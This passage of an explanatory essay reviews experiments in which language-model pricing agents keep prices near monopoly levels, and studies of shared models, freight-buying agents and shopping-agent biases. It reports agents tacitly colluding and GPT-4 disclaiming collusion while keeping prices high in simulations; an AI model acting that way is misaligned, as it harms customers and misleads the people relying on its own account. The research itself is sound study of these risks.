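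Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the profit prompt, sellers earned close to the monopoly profit and sometimes charged more than a monopolist would. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the profit gain was about 0.55. When asked whether a lower price usually sells more, the profit-prompt agents answered yes all 20 times, so the prompts changed what the agents focused on rather than the information they had. This difference in focus led customers to pay noticeably more under the profit prompt.

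High prices also appeared when demand varied at random and when one seller's product was better than the other's. In another test, the researchers changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. A seller that puts less weight on future profit has more reason to undercut, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. References to price wars were 1.7 times as common in the agents' plans, perhaps because the new wording prompted more reasoning about the future.

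Similar behaviour can help buyers at a seller's expense. Fish and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each agent's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the agents were told that lower winning bids are more profitable, compared with 0.6% when they were told that higher bids win more often.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, using the profit prompt and a high level of reasoning. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The average profit gain was about 0.43, well below GPT-4's with the same prompt, but profits were still clearly above the competitive level.

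### Do the agents fear a price war?

Fish and colleagues did not force an agent to cut its price, so they looked for a strategy in other ways, starting with the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans. Only 239 sentences mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and most came from agents given the profit prompt.

The reasons a language model writes down may have little to do with its actions. To test the connection, the researchers went back to an early round of a finished run, deleted the agent's notes, inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another run, and let the agent choose a price again. Across 3,024 such tests, prices rose by an average of 0.039, which is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Inserting a sentence about undercutting lowered prices by almost the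 same amount.

These tests show that a plan to avoid a price war can cause an agent to charge more. They don't show how much of the original high price came from trying to avoid one. Deleting the agent's other notes may also have affected its choice, but inserting sentences about undercutting had the opposite effect, which suggests that the content of the inserted plan mattered.

Fish and colleagues also measured how agents reacted to each other during ordinary play. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent given the profit prompt set its next price about 0.01 lower, and part of the reduction carried over into later rounds. An agent given the undercutting prompt lowered its price by only about 0.002. They describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments.

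Taken at face value, however, the reactions are too mild to deter undercutting. If a seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there, the profit-prompt figures imply that its rival would eventually lower its own price by only about 0.05, to 1.87. The undercutter would then earn about 0.39 per round, up from 0.34. The agents might react more sharply to such a large cut, but an average of their reactions to ordinary price movements can't show whether they would. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence of high prices and some evidence that fear of a price war contributes to them, but it does not establish that the agents would punish a cut hard enough to make it unprofitable.

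Evidence from a different kind of market also suggests that language models' high prices are not just the result of poor decisions. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) studies a market in which firms choose how much to produce, and total output determines the price. Language models, especially GPT-4, made good decisions against rivals that always produced the competitive amount and against rivals that chose the most profitable response to the previous round. When the models faced one another, they produced less, and the price rose to as much as double the competitive level. (The abstract says "200% above", which would be triple.) The models could evidently compete when their rivals did, but we cannot tell from this comparison alone whether they were using threats.

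A firm cannot find out whether its pricing agent will keep prices high by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, the response was that it would not and that such behaviour was unethical. But the same model family had kept prices high in their simulations.

### Do prices come down in longer games?

The consultancy Keystone reached a different result with a setup based on that of Fish and colleagues. In the blog post *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues describe using the profit prompt with two newer models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. They ran each model eight times, with 3,000 rounds per run instead of 300. The agents tried various prices, then gradually lowered them, generally settling at the competitive level.

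Bagaria and colleagues suggest that smarter models compete prices down sooner because they react to each other faster. The reasoning model o3-mini reached the competitive price in 500 to 700 rounds, while GPT-4o took longer and sometimes had not reached it after 3,000. GPT-4o was also poorly suited to the test, since it found the best price for a lone seller in only a third of its attempts.

The length of the game may explain much of the disagreement. Even o3-mini took more than 300 rounds to reach the competitive price, so a 300-round experiment would have missed it. Fish and colleagues' GPT-5.2 runs ended at 300 rounds, and nobody knows whether their prices would have fallen later. Even if prices eventually fall, as Keystone found, they can stay high long enough to do harm. 500 rounds would take well over a year for a shop that sets its price once a day, and more than 40 years for an industry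 that changes prices once a month. Over those 40 years, costs, products and the models themselves would change.

### What the agent sees can matter more than the model

Experiments from autumn 2026 suggest another reason results differ. Bichler and colleagues, whose October 2026 paper includes the UCB test, compared several ways of connecting a language model to a market. Most of their agents used Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

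Agents set up like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices near the monopoly level in the standard market. They also charged high prices when the products were identical and the cheaper seller took every customer, leaving customers only 15% of the total gains from trade. Most of the standard learning programs had priced close to cost in that market.

The researchers also built agents that were cheaper to run because the model didn't set a price every round. It chose a probability for each of 21 prices, and software drew prices from that list for the next 25 or 50 rounds. The model received a summary of how well each of its own prices had performed, but did not see its rival's prices. When two such agents competed in the market with identical products, prices fell close to cost, and customers kept 95% of the gains.

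To find out which of these changes mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the standard market and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each version. Having the agents choose probabilities instead of a single price made no real difference. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the round-by-round history with a summary cut the price increase roughly in half. With all the changes combined, the price was only 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The runs varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

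The agents' written notes changed in the same way. When the agents could see the rival's prices and the full history, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, for instance how to avoid a price war. When the rival's prices were hidden and the history was summarised, only 3% to 6% did. Agents that see only their own results seem to look for whatever price sells, while agents that can watch a rival start to consider how it will react.

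Hiding rivals' prices from pricing agents is still not a reliable remedy. Bichler and colleagues warn that the effect depends on the opponent, and markets of agents with different setups produced other patterns. With older kinds of pricing software, hiding rivals' prices can even lead to higher prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) analyses sellers that estimate demand statistically from past sales. If every seller ignores its rivals' prices and experiments too little, prices can settle almost anywhere, including close to the monopoly level. Sellers that include rivals' prices in their estimates end up at the competitive price. They also earn more than sellers that leave those prices out, so each firm has a reason to include them. A rule that hid competitors' prices from all pricing software might therefore restrain some language-model agents but make some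 statistical programs less competitive.

Adding more sellers did not reliably lower prices either. In single runs with agents set up like those of Fish and colleagues, three sellers repeatedly undercut one another and then raised their prices again, while four sellers all charged the highest possible price from round 74 onward. Two agents using the newer GPT-5.6 Terra at medium reasoning also alternated between undercutting each other and raising prices. Their market price averaged 0.29 over the last 100 rounds, with a cost of 0.10 and a maximum price of 0.36. This fits poorly with Keystone's suggestion that smarter models compete more, but it is only one run of 300 rounds.

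Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their results, noting that an agent in one of these high-price markets might still earn more by changing its strategy, even after its rivals responded. They have not tested this, so their experiments show that language-model agents can keep prices high, but not whether threats hold those prices in place.

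## When are rival firms' AI agents in effect one decision-maker?

In most of the language-model pricing experiments, the rival sellers used the same model with the same instructions, so the high prices may depend on that similarity. The CyberCat Institute raised a broader form of this concern in 2023. Economists usually treat each firm as an individual that makes its own decisions, but the institute argued that when firms rely on AI, "decisions that look independent are secretly connected". Firms may buy ready-made software from the same supplier, as airlines do for pricing, or all use one AI system, such as GPT. The institute expected language models to make the problem worse but acknowledged that almost nothing was known about them.

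### What do connected firms share?

Suppose the two kettle wholesalers each get a pricing agent. If the wholesalers buy them from the same vendor, both agents may follow rules that the vendor wrote, such as matching any price cut within an hour. If the wholesalers subscribe to the same market data, an error in the data will affect both agents' decisions. If the agents run on the same model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's responses), they will tend to answer similar questions in similar ways. If the agents share a memory, one could use what the other has recorded, for instance that the other's wholesaler has a full warehouse and needs to sell. And if the agents can exchange messages, they can agree to charge $16.

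Some of these connections already exist. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) reports that Alibaba uses a language-model system to recommend prices to sellers on its Xianyu marketplace, so competing sellers can get their advice from the same source. It also cites OpenAI's 2024 announcement that 92% of Fortune 500 companies used its products, although those companies do not necessarily use them to set prices.

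Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, so that their choices and errors are correlated. Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). According to Cao and Hu's summary, they were concerned that firms using identical algorithms all miss the same opportunities, which makes decisions worse overall. High prices are a different kind of harm, because the firms may benefit from them.

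A provider runs many copies of the same model weights, so the CyberCat Institute's description of GPT as a "single instance" that everybody calls can mislead if taken literally. Each copy responds to the text in the request it receives. One wholesaler's costs, instructions and notes are not in a rival's requests unless the provider or a vendor stores and reuses them. Two firms that call the same model therefore normally share its dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways, but not memory or aims.

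Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) gives a clear example of a shared disposition. Lee put low-cost models from four companies in charge of competing sellers, who could not communicate. In the first round, with no history to go on, sellers using Google's Gemini charged exactly 3.00 and those using Anthropic's Claude exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model.

Copies of the same model can still have different aims, depending on their instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two copies of GPT-5 mini in the standard test market, where the competitive price is 1.47. When the agents were instructed to value future profit nearly as much as present profit, prices averaged 2.31. When they were instructed to value only immediate profit, prices averaged 1.05, barely above cost. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference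 came from the instructions.

Two firms that buy the same software do not always act as one decision-maker. Eschenbaum and colleagues' Q-learning programs generally kept prices high only against the partner they had trained with. Two copies of a language model, however, have had the same training before either firm buys access.

### How a shared leaning makes high prices look profitable

Suppose two wholesalers' agents each charge $16 in half of all weeks and $14 in the rest. If they choose independently, both charge $16 in 25% of weeks.

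Now suppose they share a leaning, which favours $16 in half of the weeks and $14 in the other half, and each agent follows it 90% of the time. Each agent still charges $16 in half of all weeks, but the chance that both do so in the same week is

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

The agents now charge different prices in only 18% of weeks, down from 50%.

This also changes what the firms' sales records seem to show. With the demand given earlier, each wholesaler makes $36,000 a week if both charge $16 and $32,000 if both charge $14. If their prices differ, the one charging $14 makes $40,000 and the one charging $16 makes $24,000. A wholesaler therefore earns more at $14 than at $16, whichever of the two prices its rival charges.

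| | Average profit in weeks at $14 | Average profit in weeks at $16 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | $36,000 | $30,000 |
| Agents with a shared leaning | $33,440 | $33,840 |

When the agents are independent, the averages in a wholesaler's records correctly show that $14 pays better. When the agents share a leaning, a wholesaler that charges $16 usually has a rival charging $16 too, so the averages make $16 look slightly better. A manager who relied on those averages, or software that learned from them, would draw the wrong conclusion.

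### Cao and Hu's feedback loop

Cao and Hu build a theory of rising prices on this effect. In each round, two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and both follow its recommendation. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If both charge the high price, each earns 2r, where r is a number between 1 and 2. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns 2 + r and the other earns r. With r = 1.5, a seller earns 3 when both prices are high but 3.5 when it undercuts the other.

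In each round, the language model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, and the sellers cannot see which. Cao and Hu call the probability of the high-price mode the model's propensity, θ. Each seller's recommendation matches the mode with probability ρ, the output fidelity, and mismatches are independent between the two sellers. In the kettle example, θ was 0.5 and ρ was 0.9. Output fidelity is higher when sellers set the model to give consistent answers, and when they rarely overrule it.

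After a batch of rounds, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' prices and profits. The propensity rises if high-price recommendations earned more on average than low-price ones, and falls if they earned less. The sellers then use the retrained model, and the cycle repeats.

Whether high prices can last depends on a threshold for output fidelity:

ρ꜀ = [1 + √((2 − r)/r)] / 2

With r = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.79. Below it, the two recommendations differ so often that low prices earn more on average, and the propensity falls to zero wherever it started. Above it, the starting propensity determines which of two long-run outcomes occurs. If ρ is 0.85 and the batches are very large, a model that starts with a propensity below about 0.15 ends up permanently in the low-price mode. A model that starts higher ends up with a propensity of about 0.85, and both sellers then charge the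 high price in about 61% of rounds.

The propensity stops rising before it reaches 1 because undercutting becomes very profitable when most prices are high. A seller that receives a low-price recommendation then almost always faces a rival charging a high price and earns 3.5, so the retraining data begin to favour low prices again. If output fidelity is perfect, the sellers always receive the same recommendation, so nobody undercuts and prices end up high in every round.

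With small batches, the outcome depends partly on chance. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size, with ρ at 0.85 and a starting propensity of 0.5. The high-price outcome appeared in 15% of runs when the model was retrained after every round, 70% when it was retrained after every 4 rounds, 95% after every 16 and 100% after every 64. They conclude that infrequent retraining, which providers prefer because retraining is expensive, makes high prices more likely. If the model starts with a strong enough preference for low prices, however, infrequent retraining makes high prices less likely, because large batches preserve that preference.

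Cao and Hu point out that adding enough randomness to the recommendations would guarantee low prices in the long run. But firms have little reason to do this, because they want consistent prices that they can explain.

But real pricing agents may not fit the theory. Nobody has shown that a language model has a mode that switches between rounds and is the same for every customer. Real agents' requests also contain different costs and sales histories, whereas the sellers in the theory supply no history. A news story that reaches both agents on the same day could act like such a mode, but it would be a shared input rather than a property of the model.

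There is also little evidence that AI providers retrain models on sellers' results. Cao and Hu cite a default setting in Google's Gemini, a 2025 change to Anthropic's consumer terms, and an xAI programme that offers developers $150 a month in credits for sharing their data. The first two concern consumer accounts, and the xAI programme covers only developers who choose to join. None shows a provider retraining a model on rival firms' profits. A pricing vendor that adjusted one model using all its customers' results would fit the theory much better.

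### When rivals make the same mistakes about customers

A shared model can reduce competition even without retraining or repeated play. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) analyse a market in which two firms sell the same product and offer each customer either the list price or a discount. Some customers would pay the list price, while others would buy only at a discount. Each firm uses an algorithm to predict which type a customer is, and the predictions are sometimes wrong. The effect on competition depends on whether the two algorithms are wrong about the same customers.

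Suppose each algorithm is right 80% of the time for both types of customer. The table shows how often a customer receives no discount from either firm.

| Type of customer | Independent errors | Identical algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay the list price | 64% | 80% |
| Would buy only at a discount | 4% | 20% |

A customer who would pay the list price benefits when one firm mistakenly offers a discount, and identical algorithms make this less likely. A customer who would buy only at a discount goes without if neither firm offers one. Identical algorithms make that five times as likely, even though each algorithm is as accurate as before. Jo and colleagues prove that consumers always do worse as errors become more correlated, provided both firms continue to follow their algorithms.

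Firms do not always gain, since they too lose the sale when a customer goes without. They prefer correlated errors if customers are sensitive enough to price. Let σ be the chance that a customer who would pay the list price does pay it even though the other firm is offering a discount. Firms prefer correlation when

σ < (Rh − 1) / [2h(R − 1)],

where R is the profit on a list-price sale divided by the profit on a discounted one, and h is the fraction of customers who would pay the list price. If R is 2 and three-quarters of customers would pay the list price, the limit is one third. Below that, a firm that asks for the list price while its rival offers a discount loses so many sales that it would rather both made the same mistakes.

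Jo and colleagues also show that a firm will sometimes choose a less accurate algorithm because its errors match a competitor's. To do this, the firm must know a good deal about the competitor's algorithm, and their model assumes that it does. The harm to customers could also arise without any such plan, if two firms independently bought the best prediction software available.

### Do prices fall when the agents differ?

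If prices stay high because the agents are alike, making the agents less alike should lower prices. Keppo and colleagues tested this in the standard market, mostly with a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They ran each combination 10 times. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase over 1.47 |
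|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller language model | 1.78 | 21% |
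| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

Prices never settled in the two Q-learning tests or with five agents. For these cases, the table gives the lowest price in the final round, which understates what the average customer would pay.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between AI agents is fragile because real firms differ in many ways. Their results support the narrower claim that replacing a patient agent with an impatient one lowers prices. The mismatch itself seems to add very little to that effect. The patient and impatient agents together charged 1.62, close to the midpoint of 1.64 between the price of two patient agents and the price of two impatient ones. With GPT-5 mini, the mixed pair charged 2.00, well above the midpoint of 1.68, so the mismatch did not disrupt high prices there.

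The data test has a similar problem, because the agent that differed from its rival also had less information. Keppo and colleagues did not test two agents that both lacked the rival's prices, so the fall to 7% could come from the missing information rather than from the difference between the agents. This is plausible because hiding rival prices from both agents cut the price increase roughly in half in Bichler and colleagues' experiment. The effect was also weaker with GPT-5 mini, whose prices were 42% above the competitive level when one agent lacked data, compared with 57% when both had it.

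Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program disrupted high prices more. The Q-learning program had trained against another Q-learning program. Its price jumped around, and the language model could not stabilise it.

Model size made almost no difference to the price, although a large model paired with a small one took an average of 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two large ones. Both sizes were versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen models, so they shared much of their training. The result shows that a less capable agent does not necessarily bring down high prices, but we can infer little from it about models from different companies.

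Keppo and colleagues understate the price increases for three or more sellers because they measure them against the competitive price for two. Competition is stronger with more sellers, so the competitive price is lower. Under the market's demand formula, it is about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Measured against these prices, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%. The average price of 2.00 with three agents is also exactly what a single owner of all three products would charge, though the agents may have settled on it because it is a round number.

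### Mixing models from different companies

Lee's experiment is a better test of whether customers are protected when rival sellers buy their AI models from different companies. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds in a version of the standard market, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The table gives the profit gain, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

| Four sellers | Profit gain |
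|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 |
| All GPT | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 |
| One of each | 0.02 |

The GPT sellers' figure is negative because their prices were too high, not because they competed hard. They charged an average of 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, which drove customers away.

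The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets that combined Gemini and Claude had a higher profit gain than markets with only one of them, although prices were highest when all four sellers used Gemini. Only the market with one of each model was significantly more competitive than the average single-model market, and half of its runs ended near the competitive level. Most effects of particular mixtures are uncertain because they are no longer statistically significant after Lee corrects for the number of tests.

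The outcome seems to depend on each model's opening price and when it stops adjusting. Gemini started at 3.00, cut its price during roughly the first 30 rounds, and then mostly held it. Claude started at 2.50 and also stopped adjusting early. After that, neither usually responded to a new price cut, so two firms could use models from different companies and still be stuck at a high price. Cao and Hu suggest that different companies' models might have similar tendencies because they learn from much of the same public text, some smaller models learn by imitating the outputs of larger ones, and human raters at different companies reward similar answers.

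The firm whose agent keeps the price up may not benefit most. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and had a profit gain of 0.59, while DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 0.87. A firm can therefore profit from a rival's high-price agent while its own agent looks like the cheaper option.

Bichler and colleagues found a related pattern when language-model agents differed in setup. One agent saw its rival's prices and named a single price each round, while the other saw only its own results and chose probabilities for possible prices. The first could keep its price high while the other learned to charge just below it. Occasionally the first agent cut its price to win back sales, then soon raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost even though the agents behaved quite differently.

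Other evidence on mixed markets supports the same conclusion. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had pairs of models choose how much to produce, and found about as much collusion between different companies' models as between copies of the same one. In field data from German petrol stations, margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that both rivals have to automate for margins to rise, but not that they have to buy the same product.

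The CyberCat Institute's claim therefore holds in a limited form. Copies of one model behave alike in ways their owners may not notice, and this can keep prices high. But the same can happen when rivals use different models, and firms that share a model can still compete hard if they instruct their agents to.

### When joint control lowers prices

Customers are not always worse off when firms stop deciding independently. Suppose a pottery makes mugs at a cost of $2 each and a shop sells them. To sell q mugs an hour, the shop must charge p = 10 − q dollars per mug.

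When the two firms decide separately, the pottery sets a wholesale price w and the shop adds its own margin. The shop earns (10 − q − w) × q, which is highest when q = (10 − w)/2. The pottery, knowing this, earns (w − 2) × (10 − w)/2, which is highest when w = 6. The shop therefore sells 2 mugs at $8 each. The pottery earns $8 and the shop $4, or $12 together.

Under joint control, the two firms earn (10 − q − 2) × q dollars from selling q mugs. They earn the most, $16, by selling 4 mugs at $6 each. Compared with separate control, customers get twice as many mugs for $2 less each, and the firms have $4 more to divide.

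The kettle wholesalers would do the opposite and raise their price from $14 to $16. The two cases differ because a wholesaler's price increase sends customers to its rival, while the pottery's increase reduces the shop's mug sales. A joint owner therefore wants both wholesalers to charge more and the pottery to charge the shop less. The Beer Game results also fit this pattern, since one model trained for the whole chain ordered much better than four trained separately.

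Running both firms' agents on the same model would not by itself produce the $6 retail price. If each agent is told to maximise its own firm's profit, the pottery's agent still has a reason to charge $6 wholesale, and the shop's agent still has a reason to add a margin. The firms could reach the better outcome without any shared AI if the pottery sold mugs to the shop at cost and charged a fixed fee of between $8 and $12 an hour. The shop would then choose to sell 4 mugs at $6, and neither firm would be worse off than before.

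A shared memory between supplier and shop is riskier than joint control. If one vendor provides both agents and lets information pass between them, the supplier's agent might learn the highest wholesale price the shop would accept. The shop would lose money, and its customers might pay more.

A tendency shared by the sellers' agents can hurt sellers as well as customers. In 4 of Lee's 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, where all the sellers had opened. Each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, and customers did so badly in these four runs that the average customer in all-Gemini markets was worse off than under a monopoly.

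Theory gives a more reassuring result for at least one market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. Such a limit would offer kettle buyers little protection, however, because much of what they lose when the price rises to $16 goes to the wholesalers, and total welfare does not count that transfer as a loss. If the firms that share a model are buyers instead, their suppliers may lose.

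## What happens when many buyers rely on the same few models?

Buyers that share a model can end up competing for the same limited stock. If fifty shops' agents all judge the same kettle wholesaler to be the best, the first few orders empty its warehouse and the other shops must look elsewhere, while rival wholesalers are left with unsold kettles. Shared judgement therefore affects which buyers are served and which suppliers get any business, as well as what everyone pays.

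*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated freight market. The buyers are shippers, firms with goods to move, and the sellers are carriers, which run the trucks.

### A freight market with fifty AI buyers

In the simulation, fifty shipper agents choose among twenty carriers every day for thirty days. Each shipper has one load a day, weighing between 5 and 30 tons. Its agent reads a list of carriers with their quoted prices, customer ratings, daily capacities and scores for specialist expertise, then names a first, second and third choice. The load goes to the first choice if that carrier has room, otherwise to the second, then the third. If all three are full, the load does not move and the shipper bears a delay cost. The simulation handles each day's loads in random order, so which shipper gets a carrier's last space is random.

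All fifty agents run on GPT-5.4 mini in the main version, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash in others. Their instructions differ only in the stated priority. Ten agents put cost first, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten specialist expertise, while ten weigh everything evenly.

Together, the carriers can move 30% more than shippers are expected to need, so nearly everyone could be served if the agents spread out. Each carrier has room for only about two to four average loads a day. After each delivery, the shipper leaves a positive review with a probability equal to the carrier's true reliability, which the agents cannot see. Some carriers start with no reviews and get none until someone picks them.

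Every carrier changes its price daily by the same rule:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.1 × (demand / capacity − 1)]

Demand here means all the tons that shippers asked the carrier to take that day, including those it turned away. Prices are per ton per unit of distance and must stay between 5% above the carrier's cost and 1.50.

Suppose a carrier charges 0.50 and can take 64 tons, and 37 of the 50 shippers make it their first choice. The average load is 16 tons, so they ask it to move 592 tons, or 9.25 times its capacity. It takes four loads, turns 33 away and raises its price by 82.5%, to about 0.91. The next day 12 shippers still ask for it. Their 192 tons are three times its capacity, so the price rises another 20%, to about 1.10. If nobody asks for the carrier on a later day, its price falls by only 10%, so the rule raises prices much faster than it lowers them. A load that three carriers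 turn away also raises all three carriers' prices.

### The first-day rush

In the paper, GPT agents choosing from one set of carriers sent 34 to 38 of their 50 first-day requests (up to 76%) to the same carrier, before any agent had traded. That carrier was also the most common first choice among Claude and Gemini agents. It was the cheapest of the very reliable established carriers, so each shipper had a sensible reason to pick it. With other sets of carriers, the favourite was different and sometimes received only 14 first choices.

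Shippers then moved away from the favourite. In one run, its price hit the 1.50 ceiling by day 13, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Shippers that had been turned away, or that cared most about cost, tried cheap carriers with few or no reviews. One of these carriers had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. It carried 81 loads and ended the month with a rating of 0.84. In human markets, newcomers can get stuck because they need customers to earn ratings but have no ratings to attract them, which crowding at the favourite prevented here.

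This correction came at the shippers' expense, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 over the month and shipper surplus halved. Ezaki and colleagues define that surplus as the value of a delivered load, set at 1.20, minus the price paid, and count an undelivered load as a loss of 0.30. The lopsided price rule probably explains part of the price increase, since the market had spare capacity throughout.

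To find out whether prices or full trucks had driven buyers away from the favourite carrier, the researchers made prices respond more slowly. At the normal speed, the favourite kept 23% of first choices on the second day. At half that speed it kept 30%, and at a fifth it kept 41%. By day 30 its share was between 15% and 17% at every speed. They conclude that the capacity limit made buyers spread out and that prices only affected how quickly they did so. However, they did not test fixed prices, and even at the slowest speed the price of a carrier with nine times too much demand would rise by 16% in a day, so capacity limits alone might not have been enough.

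### Longer lists and different models

A freight platform decides how many carriers each agent sees. When the researchers showed agents fewer than twenty carriers, each agent got its own random selection for every load. They measured concentration as the share of recent first choices that went to the three most popular carriers, averaged over the last five days. If agents chose at random, the share would be 18%.

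For GPT agents, the figure stayed between 26% and 31% when lists had three to ten carriers, and rose to 40% with fifteen and 43% with all twenty. Gemini's followed the same pattern and reached 51%. Claude's stayed between 25% and 31% at every list length.

Some of this increase is mechanical, because when each list has three names, most agents do not see the favourite and so cannot choose it. The researchers replayed the first day's choices with new random lists, holding prices and capacity fixed. The top three carriers' share rose from 44% with three names to 73% with ten and 80% with twenty. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the shape of the increase to this overlap between lists. But most of the rise in the replay came before ten names, where concentration in the full market was flat, so overlap does not explain why the jump came between ten and fifteen. It also does not explain why Claude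 agents, which received the same kinds of list, never concentrated. Because every market had twenty carriers, nobody knows whether the jump in a larger market would still come at ten names or at half of all carriers.

Even with the same model, rules and list length, the final share ranged from 31% to 69% across runs. In the most concentrated runs, one carrier still dominated at the end of the month, while in others the business had spread out. Differences between the sampled markets, such as which carriers were cheap or reliable, accounted for 76% of the variation in final share. A platform that tested its design on only one simulated set of carriers could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

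### Why showing free capacity worked and mixing models did not

The researchers tried several changes to the market with twenty carriers on every list.

| Shipper agents and display | Top three carriers' share of first choices |
|---|---|
| All GPT, normal display | 46% |
| All GPT, true reliability instead of ratings | 46% |
| All GPT, ratings that never update | 43% |
| All Gemini, normal display | 51% |
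| All Claude, normal display | 25–31% |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini in equal parts | 41% |
| All GPT, remaining capacity shown | 29% |

The figure for the normal GPT market is slightly higher than the 43% given earlier because it covers ten runs instead of five.

Showing shippers each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by about a third. The platform updated the figure during the day, so a shipper whose turn came late could see that the favourite was already full. Agents with the same preferences therefore had different information and made different choices. There was no first-day rush, so no carrier's price rose sharply, and nearly every load moved. In one such run, shippers that put reliability first paid an average of 1.09 at the end of the month, compared with 1.48 in a run without the capacity figures.

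Shipper surplus doubled, from 0.19 to 0.41, while the combined surplus of shippers and carriers rose by only 0.13, from 0.63 to 0.76. The remaining 0.09 of the shippers' gain seems to have come from carriers, through lower prices, although Ezaki and colleagues state that the gain was not a transfer because the combined surplus also rose. A popular carrier that expects lower prices may be reluctant to reveal its free space, or may understate it.

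Mixing models lowered concentration only slightly, and with five runs the difference could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the small effect to all three models preferring the same carrier on the first day. Concentration in the mixed market was also close to the average of the three single-model markets, so there is no sign that variety itself helped. The same was true of Keppo and colleagues' mixed pairs of patient and impatient sellers.

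The paper ranks a platform's choice of what to display ahead of the choice of model. Its figures don't support that ranking well, since an all-Claude market was about as spread out as the GPT market with capacity shown. But a platform can add a line to its display more easily than it can tell fifty firms which model to buy.

The most important limit of the simulation is that a carrier's quality never affects delivery. An unreliable carrier gets worse reviews but delivers every load it accepts, so shippers lose nothing by choosing it. The finding that accurate ratings made no difference may not hold where a bad carrier loses or damages goods. All fifty agents also had nearly identical instructions, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day rush as an upper bound. Firms with their own instructions and contracts would probably make the same choice less often. The carriers followed a fixed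 price rule and did not try to win over the agents.

### Rank, badges and first offers

Real sellers try to influence buyers, and experiments with shopping agents show how they might influence AI agents. The agents in these experiments buy for consumers, but a firm's purchasing agent also has to choose among competing offers.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They told each agent to choose a good product for a typical person. Between trials they shuffled the products and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and labels, so they could measure the effect of each change separately. The table shows how such changes would affect a product that an agent otherwise chose 10% of the time.

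| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 star higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models preferred lower prices about as strongly as human shoppers do. They also preferred products in the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it. If a product moved up a row, its seller could roughly double the price without selling less to Claude or GPT-4.1 agents, but could raise it by only about 17% with Gemini agents.

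These biases were hard to remove. Telling the agent to ignore position barely helped, and position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list. But an update could reverse a bias. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top. If many buyers used that model, sellers at the bottom of the page would lose sales on the day of the update, even though no product or price had changed.

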